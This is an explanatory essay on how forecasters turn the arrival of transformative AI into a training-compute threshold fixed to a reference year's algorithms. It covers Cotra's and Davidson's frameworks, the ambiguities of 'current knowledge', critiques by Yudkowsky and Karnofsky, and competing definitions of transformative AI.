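# Defining hardware-equivalent compute thresholds for transformative AI

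## Why forecasters turn a date into an amount of compute

Transformative AI (TAI) means AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Some forecasters predict when it will arrive by first estimating how much computation, or compute, it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of one fixed year, and then working out when a developer could afford that much. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote the best-known forecast of this kind, the draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Her colleague Tom Davidson built on it in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023).

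The estimated amount has no settled name. Cotra uses the term "2020 training computation requirements", and Davidson states his requirement in "effective compute". A more general name is the reference-year requirement, meaning the training compute developers would need to build TAI using only the algorithms of the reference year. Some AI laws also contain compute thresholds, but those set the size of training run at which a developer takes on legal duties and don't estimate what TAI would need.

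### Training, inference and the units

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turns an input into an output through additions and multiplications. The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them by trial and error. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives the example of a voice-recognition model that receives a recording, produces a guess and then receives the right answer, millions of times over, until its transcriptions are reliable. Running the trained model is called inference. Training happens once and takes much more compute than each use, and the developer can copy the trained model to any number of machines.

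Both are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. In a simple network, as Cotra notes, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per input, so a model with a billion parameters needs about two billion FLOP per input. Training repeats this over an enormous number of inputs and also requires calculating the adjustments to the parameters.

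FLOP is an amount of work, and FLOP/s (operations per second) is a speed. The two are often confused in older writing on the subject. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, so ten thousand of them would need about 116 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. Real chips take longer because they rarely work at full speed. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the role of compute in such forecasts, Cotra assumes that hardware achieves about a third of its peak speed. At that rate, the same work would take nearly a year.

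Forecasters usually count these totals in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blog Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 3.7 OOMs more. Davidson's median guess for the requirement, with 2020 algorithms, is 10^36 FLOP.

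### Why compute

Compute is convenient partly because it can be counted. Epoch AI points out in a May 2022 summary of Cotra's report that data and algorithms lack standard units, whereas anyone who knows which chips a developer ran and for how long can estimate the FLOP.

Converting a date into an amount of compute is useful because compute tracks what models can do with some regularity. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to models of different sizes, that predicts a model's error from its training compute, number of parameters and amount of training data. Error falls smoothly as these grow, though each further improvement of the same size requires a multiple of the compute needed for the last. Scaling laws don't predict how a lower error would affect the economy, so forecasters have to judge that separately.

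Another argument for counting compute is that researchers proposed many of the successful deep-learning methods decades before there was enough compute to make them competitive. According to Epoch AI's summary, compute had grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold since 2012. Later estimates give algorithms a far larger share of the progress, which weakens the case for ignoring algorithms but not the case for counting compute.

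Finally, the price of compute and the spending on it both follow trends that a forecaster can extend. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the cost of training grows 3.5 times a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49 times a year. Together, these rates imply that the compute in the largest runs should grow about 5.2 times a year, close to Epoch AI's direct estimate of 5 times a year for frontier language models. The match is partly luck, since the figure for performance per dollar covers only the years since 2023, while the direct estimate goes back to 2020. Both also have wide margins of error. For the yearly gain in performance per dollar, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Still, few other inputs to AI progress allow such a cross-check.

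Compute alone is not sufficient. Karnofsky objects that a developer also has to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the model a huge number of tries at the task that matters, which could be the hard part. Cotra concedes the point about data and training environments. She treats the year the compute becomes affordable as a proxy for the year TAI arrives, but thinks TAI could come later if those other ingredients are missing, or sooner if a collection of specialised systems transforms the economy before any single model can.

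### The forecasting identity

The calculation itself is short. Davidson writes it as a product of three terms:

**effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency relative to the reference year**

The first two terms give physical compute, the number of operations the hardware performs in the largest training run. The third accounts for better algorithms. If developers in a later year need only a tenth of the FLOP that the reference year's methods needed to reach the same performance, the third term is ten, and each physical FLOP counts as ten effective FLOP. Forecasters using this method expect TAI in the year when effective compute reaches the requirement.

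Suppose, with numbers invented for easy arithmetic, that transformative AI requires 10^30 FLOP with the algorithms of year 0. Suppose also that over ten years, spending on the largest training run grows a hundredfold, operations per dollar tenfold, and algorithmic efficiency a hundredfold.

| | Year 0 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
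| FLOP per dollar | 10^17 | 3.2 × 10^17 | 10^18 |
| Physical compute (FLOP) | 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 10^28 |
| Algorithmic efficiency (year 0 = 1) | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Effective compute (year-0 FLOP) | 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^27 | 10^30 |

The forecast date is year 10. The hardware then performs 10^28 operations for a training run, and the algorithms make up the remaining factor of a hundred needed to match 10^30, so no computer in the example ever performs 10^30 operations for a training run.

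Because the terms multiply, their growth rates add. Here spending contributes 0.2 OOMs a year, hardware 0.1 and algorithms 0.2, for a total of 0.5, so a gap of five OOMs takes ten years to close. A requirement ten times larger delays the date by only two years, so a forecast can be useful even when the requirement is very uncertain, up to a point. Cotra's distribution for the requirement spans about 22 OOMs, which at 0.5 OOMs a year is still a 44-year range of dates.

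Actual forecasts replace the example's single requirement with a probability distribution, so they produce a probability of TAI by each year. They also don't assume that growth continues forever. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes how Cotra models all three terms as curves that rise exponentially and then level off, with spending, for instance, limited to about 1% of the GDP of the largest country. If the requirement is above the level where the curves flatten, the method gives no date.

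### Why the requirement needs a year

In the table, 10^30 FLOP with year-0 algorithms and 10^28 FLOP with year-10 algorithms describe the same threshold. A reader who took "10^30 FLOP", given without a year, to mean year-10 algorithms would set the threshold a hundred times too high and the date four years too late.

AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, is a real example. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, whose study was Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress, retrained a series of later image classifiers and stopped each one when it matched AlexNet's original performance. According to Cotra's account, reprinted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the best model of 2019 needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet had. The amount of compute needed to reach the same performance on the same task therefore depends on the year.

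The same applies to TAI, but nobody can run the comparison because nobody has trained a TAI system. A forecaster can account for the falling compute requirement in two ways. One is to lower the requirement each year and compare it with physical compute. The other, which the identity above uses, is to keep the requirement fixed and count the efficiency gain as extra compute. Davidson treats the two as equivalent, and they are in the invented example, where 10^30 divided by 100 is 10^28, which the hardware reaches in year 10. To illustrate the second method, he suggests that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.

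### Two meanings of "hardware-equivalent"

The phrase "hardware-equivalent" can refer to a conversion between chips or to a conversion between years.

Converting between chips means expressing the capacity of different hardware as a number of one reference chip. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the capacity of the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. This means that its chips, whatever their type, can together do about as much work per second as 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The figure measures speed and involves no claim about algorithms.

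To convert a training run from one year's algorithms to another's, forecasters estimate how much compute the other year's algorithms would have needed for the same result. Effective compute and the reference-year requirement are both equivalents in this sense.

A single project can benefit from both better hardware and better algorithms. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's recent GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100, so a thousand GB300s are equivalent to about 200,000 P100s. Suppose the developer's algorithms are also ten times as efficient as those of 2016, a figure invented for this example. The thousand GB300s would then do as much in a month as 2 million P100s running the old algorithms. The factor of 200 comes from hardware measurements that anybody with the two chips can repeat. An estimate of algorithmic efficiency is much less reliable, because it depends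 on which task is used for the comparison and on whether the gain carries over to a system that does not yet exist. Forecasts of TAI nevertheless rely heavily on such estimates.

### From brain comparisons to training requirements

The idea of predicting the arrival of machine intelligence from the price of computation is about fifty years old. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), the roboticist Hans Moravec recounts how he came to it in the early 1970s, when the computers available to AI researchers ran at about a million operations per second. He compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits, estimated that matching the brain would take a trillion operations per second, and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that speed in about ten years.

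John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, disagreed. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), a reply to a paper of Moravec's, he wrote that present computers "well enough programmed" could achieve human-level intelligence, but also that current ideas might fall short even with a billion times the processing power. These remarks are consistent if the hardware needed depends on the algorithms available. In that case, a hardware requirement is not a definite quantity unless it specifies the algorithms.

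Moravec's later estimates were more careful about the brain. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina took a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2030. In the 1980s he had expected a $10,000 machine to reach a tenth of that speed by 2020 or 2030. The later forecast required a hundred times more speed per dollar but hardly changed the date, because new data showed computing costs falling faster than before.

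These forecasts were based on how fast a computer must be to run a mind. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra argues that the forecasters underestimated how hard it would be to find the program. Her central estimate for the brain is about 10^15 FLOP/s, only ten times Moravec's. But her estimates for training a model of roughly that size run from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, and a machine working at 10^15 FLOP/s would take some 300 million years to complete even the smallest of these training runs. When she included the compute needed for training, and assumed 2020 algorithms so that this amount was well defined, she got a median date of about 2050. She called the numbers "very much in flux" in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that introduced the draft.

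Davidson kept Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement but changed the assumptions about supply. He allowed more spending on the largest training runs and let AI systems speed up the research that improves chips and algorithms. He defines AGI as AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His median date for AGI is 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 he gives for Cotra's framework. Because the requirement is unchanged, the whole difference comes from how fast effective compute grows and how much AI systems can add to it once they are running.

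## What it means to hold a year's algorithms fixed

Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts both depend on the compute needed to train TAI with 2020 algorithms. No such training run will take place, because a developer who can afford a large enough one in 2040 will use 2040 methods. The size of the requirement depends on what the forecaster assumes a hypothetical developer using 2020 algorithms would know.

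### The definitions

In the first part of her report, Cotra defines the requirement as the computation needed to train a transformative model "if we had to do it using only current knowledge" (quoted in Daniel Kokotajlo, *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, 2021). She defines a transformative model as a single trained model whose copies, once in use everywhere, would bring about the transition. In her interview with Filan, she adds that the model should be able to double the economy of the day within a couple of years. She therefore fixes both what developers know and the world that the model has to change, though only the first concerns algorithms.

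In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson calls the same quantity the training FLOP needed "given today's ideas". His target is AGI, which may be one system or many working together. He also sets a lower requirement for AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and guesses that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute.

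Davidson's full report uses 2022 as its reference year, while this post uses 2020. The choice makes little difference, because by either estimate below, two years of algorithmic progress would lower the compute requirement by less than one OOM, in a distribution that spans 22 OOMs. Cotra assumes that better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years, which would lower the requirement by a factor of 1.6 to 2 between 2020 and 2022. Davidson cites an Epoch AI estimate that efficiency in image recognition doubles every ten months, which would make the factor about 5.

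### What the requirement does not measure

The reference-year requirement differs from both the compute that TAI will actually use, which better algorithms will have reduced by then, and the least compute that could possibly suffice. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) imagines a "Textbook from the Future" that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. The minimum is the same in every year because it doesn't depend on what anybody knows. The reference-year requirement should fall towards that minimum as researchers learn more.

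The brain's own compute, which Cotra puts at about 10^15 FLOP/s, is a third quantity. Over the billion seconds in 32 years it adds up to 10^24 FLOP, only about ten times what GPT-3 took to train. This figure doesn't change with the year either, so a forecaster who used it directly as the requirement would have got the same answer in 1980 as in 2020, ignoring forty years of research.

Cotra therefore adjusts the brain figure for the quality of 2020 designs. She tells Filan that human designs tend to be worse than nature's but improve over time. Eyes are smaller than cameras, take fewer resources to make and, by her comparison, have many more megapixels. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but take far more resources to make. She guesses that 2020 architectures were a couple of OOMs worse than evolution's, then subtracts one OOM because a transformative model need not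 do everything a brain does. This gives a model that runs at about 10^16 FLOP/s. An estimate for 2030 should use a smaller penalty. Her estimate thus depends on the year through a judgement about how good designs were at the time, and the evidence for that judgement is mostly analogy.

### Three readings of "2020 algorithms"

The phrase "only current knowledge" could mean that developers take the models and training methods published by 2020 and simply make them larger. This is the *published-methods reading*.

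Alternatively, under the *cheap-compute reading*, the researchers of 2020 suddenly receive an enormous amount of cheap compute and have a few years to learn how to use it. They start from what was known at the time, but they can run experiments, combine methods and fix whatever breaks.

On the *hindsight reading*, somebody looks back from a later year and picks the best recipe that uses only ideas available in 2020, including combinations that nobody had thought to try.

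The compute requirement should be highest on the published-methods reading, because it gives developers the least freedom. It should usually be lowest on the hindsight reading, though researchers with cheap compute might also find a new idea by chance.

Cotra's text fits the cheap-compute reading best. She expects researchers to look for designs that do more computation per parameter, since a model with fewer parameters needs less data. Her distribution also gives some weight to re-running evolution in simulation, which nobody had published a method for at anything like that scale. Some of her wording does suggest merely enlarged models, as when she estimates the number of parameters by asking what would happen "if we simply scaled up" the largest networks of the time. But she uses that to get one number, which she immediately adjusts to account for those designs. The hindsight reading fits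 badly too, because Cotra adds a penalty for the quality of 2020 architectures, and a forecaster who already assumed the best possible use of 2020 ideas would have no reason to do that.

The time given to the imaginary researchers also matters. In a month they could do little more than enlarge what they had, while in ten years they would be using the algorithms of 2030. A few years is a compromise, long enough for them to learn to use the new machines but too short for the whole field to move to new algorithms.

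Whichever reading a forecaster chooses, the measure of algorithmic progress has to count exactly the improvements that the requirement doesn't already assume, and often it doesn't. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* quotes a definition by Epoch AI's researchers, in which effective compute is the increase in scale that would have given the same performance "absent innovation". That baseline is close to the published-methods reading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that TAI needs 10^36 FLOP with published 2020 methods, but that researchers with cheap compute would soon have found a trick that reduced this to 10^35. Researchers actually find the trick in 2022. A forecaster who sets the requirement at 10^35 and also counts the trick as algorithmic progress has counted it twice. If effective compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year, this double counting makes the forecast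 date two years too early.

### Hard cases

Three kinds of advance made since the reference year show how much the readings differ. Any forecaster has to decide whether the imaginary developer may use each advance, and the table gives my rough judgments under each reading.

| Advance | Published methods | Cheap compute | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better split between model size and data | No | Almost certainly | Yes |
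| Step-by-step reasoning trained by reinforcement learning | No | Probably | Yes |
| New architecture | No | Only if experiments would soon have found it | Depends on what counts as an idea |

A developer can spend a training budget on a larger model or on more data. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data. The finding came from comparing several hundred training runs and required no new component. Researchers who suddenly had abundant compute would have made that comparison early, so only the published-methods reading excludes the finding.

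Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good outcomes. Since 2024, developers have used it to train language models to write out their reasoning before they answer. No method published in 2020 did this, but its components existed. In July 2020, Cotra suggested that developers could improve code-writing models by rewarding code that ran without errors and passed tests, some of which the model might write itself. The field lacked a model good enough to earn such rewards often, but cheap compute would have let developers train one. It is less certain that researchers would have thought of rewarding long chains of reasoning.

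New architectures are the hardest case. Cotra's report cites GShard, a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that each input uses only some of its parameters, so that design was already known in 2020 even though it became common later. The transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3, is a better test for a forecaster whose reference year is 2016, because it was published in 2017 but built entirely from operations that researchers knew in 2016. If any arrangement of known operations counts as an old idea, the hindsight reading allows every possible architecture, and the requirement becomes the least compute that could suffice. A stricter forecaster has to decide when an arrangement becomes a new idea, and no measurement settles that.

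The published-methods reading has the opposite problem. If the old methods stop improving at some scale, no amount of compute will be enough, and the requirement has no finite value. The cheap-compute reading avoids both extremes, but the forecaster has to guess how a counterfactual history would have gone.

### Unlimited compute

With unlimited compute, developers would hardly need good algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on the dispute over Cotra's report, gives the example of a Go program that searches every possible continuation of the game. Such a program is easy to write but would need far more compute than exists, because Go has about 10^170 legal positions. If effective compute started at GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP and grew by 0.5 OOMs a year, a program could not check each position even once for nearly 300 years, and growth would have levelled off long before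 then.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to AI. Researchers in 1960 knew so little about designing a mind that, if they had been given a hypercomputer, their least compute-intensive quick route might have been a huge evolutionary tournament among computer programs, requiring about 10^43 operations. He estimates that gradient descent, the method by which modern networks adjust their parameters, lowered that requirement by about ten OOMs. Kokotajlo also grants that enough compute would produce TAI, since neural networks can approximate any function and developers could search for the right architecture. He thinks the real disagreement is whether a "large but not too large" amount would be enough.

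A requirement can therefore be finite and still be useless for forecasting.

Even brute search needs a way to recognise success as well as compute. In Go, the rules determine who has won. For TAI, somebody would have to design an examination or a simulated world in which only generally intelligent programs do well. Compute can run such a world, but developers have to know what to put in it. This is one reason to keep some probability in Davidson's "no amount would be enough" bucket.

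### A trillion times more compute

To illustrate the counterfactual, Kokotajlo imagines that in 2016 a Compute Fairy makes every computer 10^12 times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. Projects that really used about 10^23 FLOP, such as GPT-3 and DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, use 10^35 instead. Kokotajlo asks what developers could build by the end of 2020 and how likely it is that the result would be transformative. He treats that likelihood as the probability that the 2020 requirement is 10^35 FLOP or less.

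He describes five projects that would fit the budget, at least roughly:

| Project | What developers do | Where the compute goes |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar | Train a brain-sized version of AlphaStar on 30,000 games, and on predicting text and video | About 10^34 FLOP for the games |
| Amp(GPT-7) | Train a language model with 10^17 parameters, let copies divide tasks among themselves, and select the groups that do best | About 10^34 FLOP for training and 10^35 for selection |
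| Crystal Nights | Breed virtual animals for intelligence in a simulated world | Cotra's figure for repeating evolution is about 10^41 FLOP, so breeding has to be a million times cheaper |
| Skunkworks | Design machines by simulated trial and error | Simulations a million times more detailed, with 1,000 variants of each design over 1,000 generations |
| Neuromorph | Simulate an approximate copy of a scanned human brain for a year, then vary it and repeat | About 10^25 FLOP per run, for 10 billion runs |

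Kokotajlo puts the probability of TAI in this story at 90%, and says it would be 99% if he ignored unknown unknowns and other people's disagreement. Cotra's median is roughly 10^35 FLOP, so her answer would be about 50%. Kokotajlo estimates that someone who answers 80% and otherwise accepts Cotra's model should expect TAI around 2040 instead of 2050.

Forecasters normally imagine a technology and ask how much compute it would take. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post notes that this assumes the technology is a sensible use of that compute, when there may be an easier way to get the same result. The story starts from a fixed compute budget instead, which makes the easier ways more visible. It also comes close to the cheap-compute reading, because developers have time to adapt. If anything it is too generous, because by the end of 2020 the researchers in the story have spent five years experimenting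 on machines a trillion times faster, and would know a good deal that the real researchers of 2020 did not.

The bigger weakness is that we can calculate from the budgets what developers could run, but not what those runs would produce. Ten billion simulated brain-years is a lot of trial and error, but nobody knows whether it is enough to find an intelligent brain. The five projects could also all fail for the same reason. Kokotajlo mentions that intelligence might require some special structure that only an even larger blind search would find, though he considers this unlikely. His 90% is best read as a considered intuition, as is Cotra's 50%.

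### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks that the whole approach is mistaken. He writes his essay as a dialogue, in which he also invents the replies of a character named OpenPhil, so those replies are his guesses at what Cotra's side would argue. His argument runs as follows:

1. The arrival date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know, and how much compute AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Only the availability of compute is easy to graph.
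2. Over several decades, researchers will find new methods, and they will use whichever is cheapest.
3. A new method is not the old method with fewer operations. It spends compute in a different way.
4. A compute figure for the old method, even with a steady discount for progress, therefore says little about when AGI will arrive.

Cotra could accept the first two premises, since her model includes a term for algorithmic progress. She and Yudkowsky disagree about whether that term can represent a change of method. Yudkowsky argues that it can't, by comparing compute with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because machines use energy so differently from brains. He argues that comparing compute seems more reasonable only because people know less about how brains and future AI systems use it. The analogy proves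 less than he wants, because within one family of methods, more training compute reliably produces lower error, and nothing similar holds for watts.

Yudkowsky's better argument applies Cotra's assumption to the past. If the compute needed halves every two to three years, researchers using only pre-2017 techniques, without transformers, should be able to match GPT-2 with about twice its compute. A program built with 2006 technology should be able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Yudkowsky finds this absurd. In 2006, networks with many layers barely worked, and extra compute helped little. The winning entry in a 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models because there was no standard way to use the same effort to build one better model.

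He reports no experiment, so the true factors are unknown, but the examples show that a conversion factor exists only at a level of performance that both methods can reach. Researchers could compare later image classifiers with AlexNet because the target was AlexNet's own performance. If the networks of 2006 could not have learned professional-level Go with any amount of compute, there is no factor to calculate. The objection is weaker under the cheap-compute reading, since researchers in 2006 with vastly more compute might have worked out how to train deep networks within a few years. But that is a guess about history, and a steady halving rate doesn't help anyone make it.

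### Karnofsky's bound

Shortly before Yudkowsky's essay appeared, Karnofsky conceded much of this in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees that Cotra's framework "acts as if" developers will build TAI by brute-force trial and error, and thinks they almost certainly won't. He expects narrow AI systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually take on broader work, until some combination of them automates enough of science and technology to be transformative. There would then be no single "master run" whose compute to compare with the requirement.

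He instead uses the requirement as a bound. If training with 2020 methods would work and developers can afford it by some year *T*, TAI should arrive by then, provided that they also have the data and everything else they need. They will switch to another method only if it gets them there sooner or more cheaply. New methods can therefore bring the date forward without breaking the bound, so Yudkowsky's second and third premises don't undermine it.

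Karnofsky's own probabilities, with the range that he could sympathise with, are:

| TAI by | His probability | Range he finds reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

He expects developers to be able to afford training runs for models ten times the size of the brain by 2060, even on tasks where each attempt takes a lot of computation, and as many computations as all animals in history have performed by 2100.

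The bound holds only if the old methods would work. Yudkowsky doubts that they would, and suspects that the exact GPT architecture, enlarged to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thinks that something close to that architecture probably would work. Later models have far surpassed GPT-3, but their developers also changed the training methods, so their success doesn't show whether the old methods would have been enough. The bound is more likely to hold on the cheap-compute reading, because the imaginary developers may change the methods too.

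If TAI arrived no later than the year the compute became affordable, the probability of TAI by any year would be at least as high as the probability of affordable compute by then. Astral Codex Ten gives Cotra's results as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Karnofsky's probabilities for similar dates are lower, so they don't follow from this bound alone. He says he would normally translate his "mild surprise" at no TAI by 2060 into a 60–65% chance of TAI by then, but he reduced it because he thinks such a claim carries a burden of proof.

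More importantly, an estimate of the latest date by which TAI will arrive gives no reason to rule out an early arrival. Karnofsky says he would have trouble sympathising with anyone who put TAI by 2036 above 50%, partly because developers probably won't be able to afford the training by then if AI has to learn tasks that take a long time to complete. This treats the training requirement as a minimum, which is correct only if nobody finds a much cheaper method first. He sees no particular reason to expect a completely different paradigm within 15 years, but that is a prediction about ideas, and Yudkowsky argues that such predictions can't be derived from compute figures.

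Karnofsky therefore stops using the requirement to estimate the most likely date and keeps the weaker claim that a shortage of compute is unlikely to hold TAI back for more than a few decades. This was still worth knowing in 2020, when many people thought TAI was too remote to plan for, but it was little help in deciding between 2030 and 2050. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of the discussion in 2026 is about dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Karnofsky's bound is compatible with all of those dates, but they could not have been derived from it.

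## Which AI the threshold is for

A compute requirement depends on both the algorithms and what the trained system has to do. If Davidson is right that performing every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as performing a fifth of them, two forecasters who both write "transformative AI" could give thresholds four orders of magnitude apart even if they agree on every technical question.

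### Definitions by effect

TAI is usually defined by its effect on the world. Open Philanthropy, which adopted this definition in 2016, found that most readers took it to mean something much smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business reports. To show the intended scale, it plotted six measures of human empowerment and well-being over recorded history. The Industrial Revolution changed these measures far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did.

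It is unclear how large an effect AI must have to count as transformative. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four published definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. They point out that nuclear weapons irreversibly changed warfare but not much of the economy, that electricity changed most industries, and that only the agricultural and industrial revolutions changed the nature of civilisation. An AI with an impact like that of nuclear weapons might need to be good at only one thing.

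According to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Cotra uses TAI to mean AI that makes gross world product grow by about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times faster than now. At those rates the economy doubles every 2.6 to 3.8 years, a little slower than the "couple of years" she mentions to Filan. Growth is an imperfect measure too. The economist Anton Korinek, who reviewed the growth report, asked "growth in what?" and noted in *Comments on GWP Growth* that economists defined such measures from a human perspective. If AI systems mostly produced things for other AI systems, gross world product might miss much of the change.

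### Definitions by ability

Cotra's "transformative model" is defined by both its effect and the kind of system it is, a single model. She tells Filan that it need not be full AGI, and she doesn't list the tasks it must perform. It can still have a compute requirement, because a single model has a single training run.

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* measures AI by the share of cognitive tasks it can readily perform, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does, so it includes a plumber's choice of what to do next but not turning the wrench. AI can "readily perform" a task if organisations could profitably make the changes needed to their software and working practices, and could finish within a year if they made this a priority. AI that can readily perform 20% of tasks could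 add about $10 trillion a year to world output, since labour earns about half of a $100 trillion economy. The report defines AGI as AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks.

Other forecasters choose a narrower ability. Karnofsky focuses on what he calls PASTA, AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. The AI Futures Project uses an "automated coder", which could take over all the programming at a leading AI company. The group forecasts its arrival partly from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

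An automated coder should need less compute than a system that automates all research, which also has to write code, or than AGI, which has to do everything else as well. A commenter on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* objects that automating machine-learning research is different from automating the entire economy, and that superintelligence could arrive before the economy is fully automated. If so, a threshold for full automation would give a date too late to help people prepare for the risks.

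### From an effect to an ability

A training run produces a model with certain abilities, but the model's effect on the economy also depends on factories, laws, customers and how many copies of it are run. To estimate the compute needed for 20–30% economic growth, a forecaster therefore has to decide which abilities would cause that growth.

**How much work AI has to take over.** In a simplified version of Davidson's growth model, if AI takes over a share *x* of tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*). If developers can run a practically unlimited amount of AI labour on the automated tasks, output rises further, until the remaining human tasks hold it back. With his best guess for how much they do so, the maximum is the cube of the minimum:

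| Share of tasks automated | Minimum rise in output | Maximum rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | About 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

If a tenfold rise in output would be transformative (roughly what ten years of growth at 25% a year would produce), AI would have to automate between 54% and 90% of tasks, depending on how severe the bottleneck is. This range comes entirely from uncertainty about economics, so better knowledge of what it takes to train AI would not narrow it.

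The simplified version also leaves out physical capital. When Davidson includes it, unlimited AGI raises output only about fourfold in the full report, or sixfold in the summary, if the stock of machinery doesn't grow. A tenfold rise would also need new factories and equipment.

Economists don't agree on what counts as cognitive work. Anthropic's model of economic scenarios divides workers by occupation, so AI can directly affect managers and office staff but not electricians. Davidson would count the part of an electrician's job that involves working out what is wrong. The same AI could therefore automate different shares of the economy in the two models.

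People may also move into work that doesn't exist yet, as they did when machines took over much of the work of the eighteenth century. A fixed list of 2020 tasks leaves out such work. Davidson suggests adding any new tasks to the requirement for AGI, but then the requirement changes with the economy, even though the algorithms are fixed.

AI that can replace workers entirely might still not meet Cotra's definition of transformative AI. RAND, a research organisation, simulated a world in which AI only assists people and one in which it can completely replace them. Annual growth was on average 3.8 percentage points higher in the second world, and RAND describes the results as an upper bound on the economic benefits. In that average case, AI that met Davidson's definition of AGI would fall short of Cotra's definition unless growth in the first world were already above 16%.

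An AI that can do half of all cognitive work has little effect if there is only enough hardware to run one copy. Davidson therefore distinguishes AI that can *perform* a share of tasks from AI that could *fully automate* them. Full automation requires enough copies to replace everyone who does those tasks.

Whether this matters depends on the size of the training run. A run of 10^36 FLOP that lasts four months needs about 10^29 FLOP/s. If each copy of the finished system needs 10^16 FLOP/s, as Davidson guesses, the same hardware could run ten trillion copies. If AGI took only 10^28 FLOP to train over the same four months, and each copy still needed 10^16 FLOP/s, the hardware could run 100,000 copies, far too few to replace the world's workers. A low training requirement would therefore bring AGI sooner, but replacing those workers might have to wait for more chips.

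Forecasters also can't infer the number of AI copies from the growth in chips alone. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

**Adoption.** Davidson's word "readily" excludes AI that would need years of reorganisation before anyone could use it. Even AI that meets this condition may go unused if regulators forbid it, customers distrust it, or companies are slow to adopt it. His model ignores these delays, and he trusts its forecasts of what AI will be able to do more than its forecasts of impact. He also leaves out the cost of running the AI, reasoning that in 2023 a company could rent enough computing power to match a brain for about $10 an hour. He acknowledges that the first system able to do a valuable task may be much more expensive to run.

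Open Philanthropy's definition allows for the delay. When it gave TAI at least a 10% chance by 2036, it meant that developments in AI might by then have "locked in" the transition, even if most of the impact came later. It suggests that the eventual effects of the Industrial Revolution may similarly have been all but guaranteed by 1810. This brings the definition closer to one based on what AI can do, since TAI can arrive before the growth does. But it also means that nobody could confirm in 2036 whether the forecast had come true.

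### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson's effective FLOP gap is the ratio of the compute needed for AGI to the compute needed for AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, both with 2020 algorithms. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, and he considers one to eight plausible. The choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a few successes such as driving could be enough to reach 5%, and at 50% AI might already be having a roughly transformative impact.

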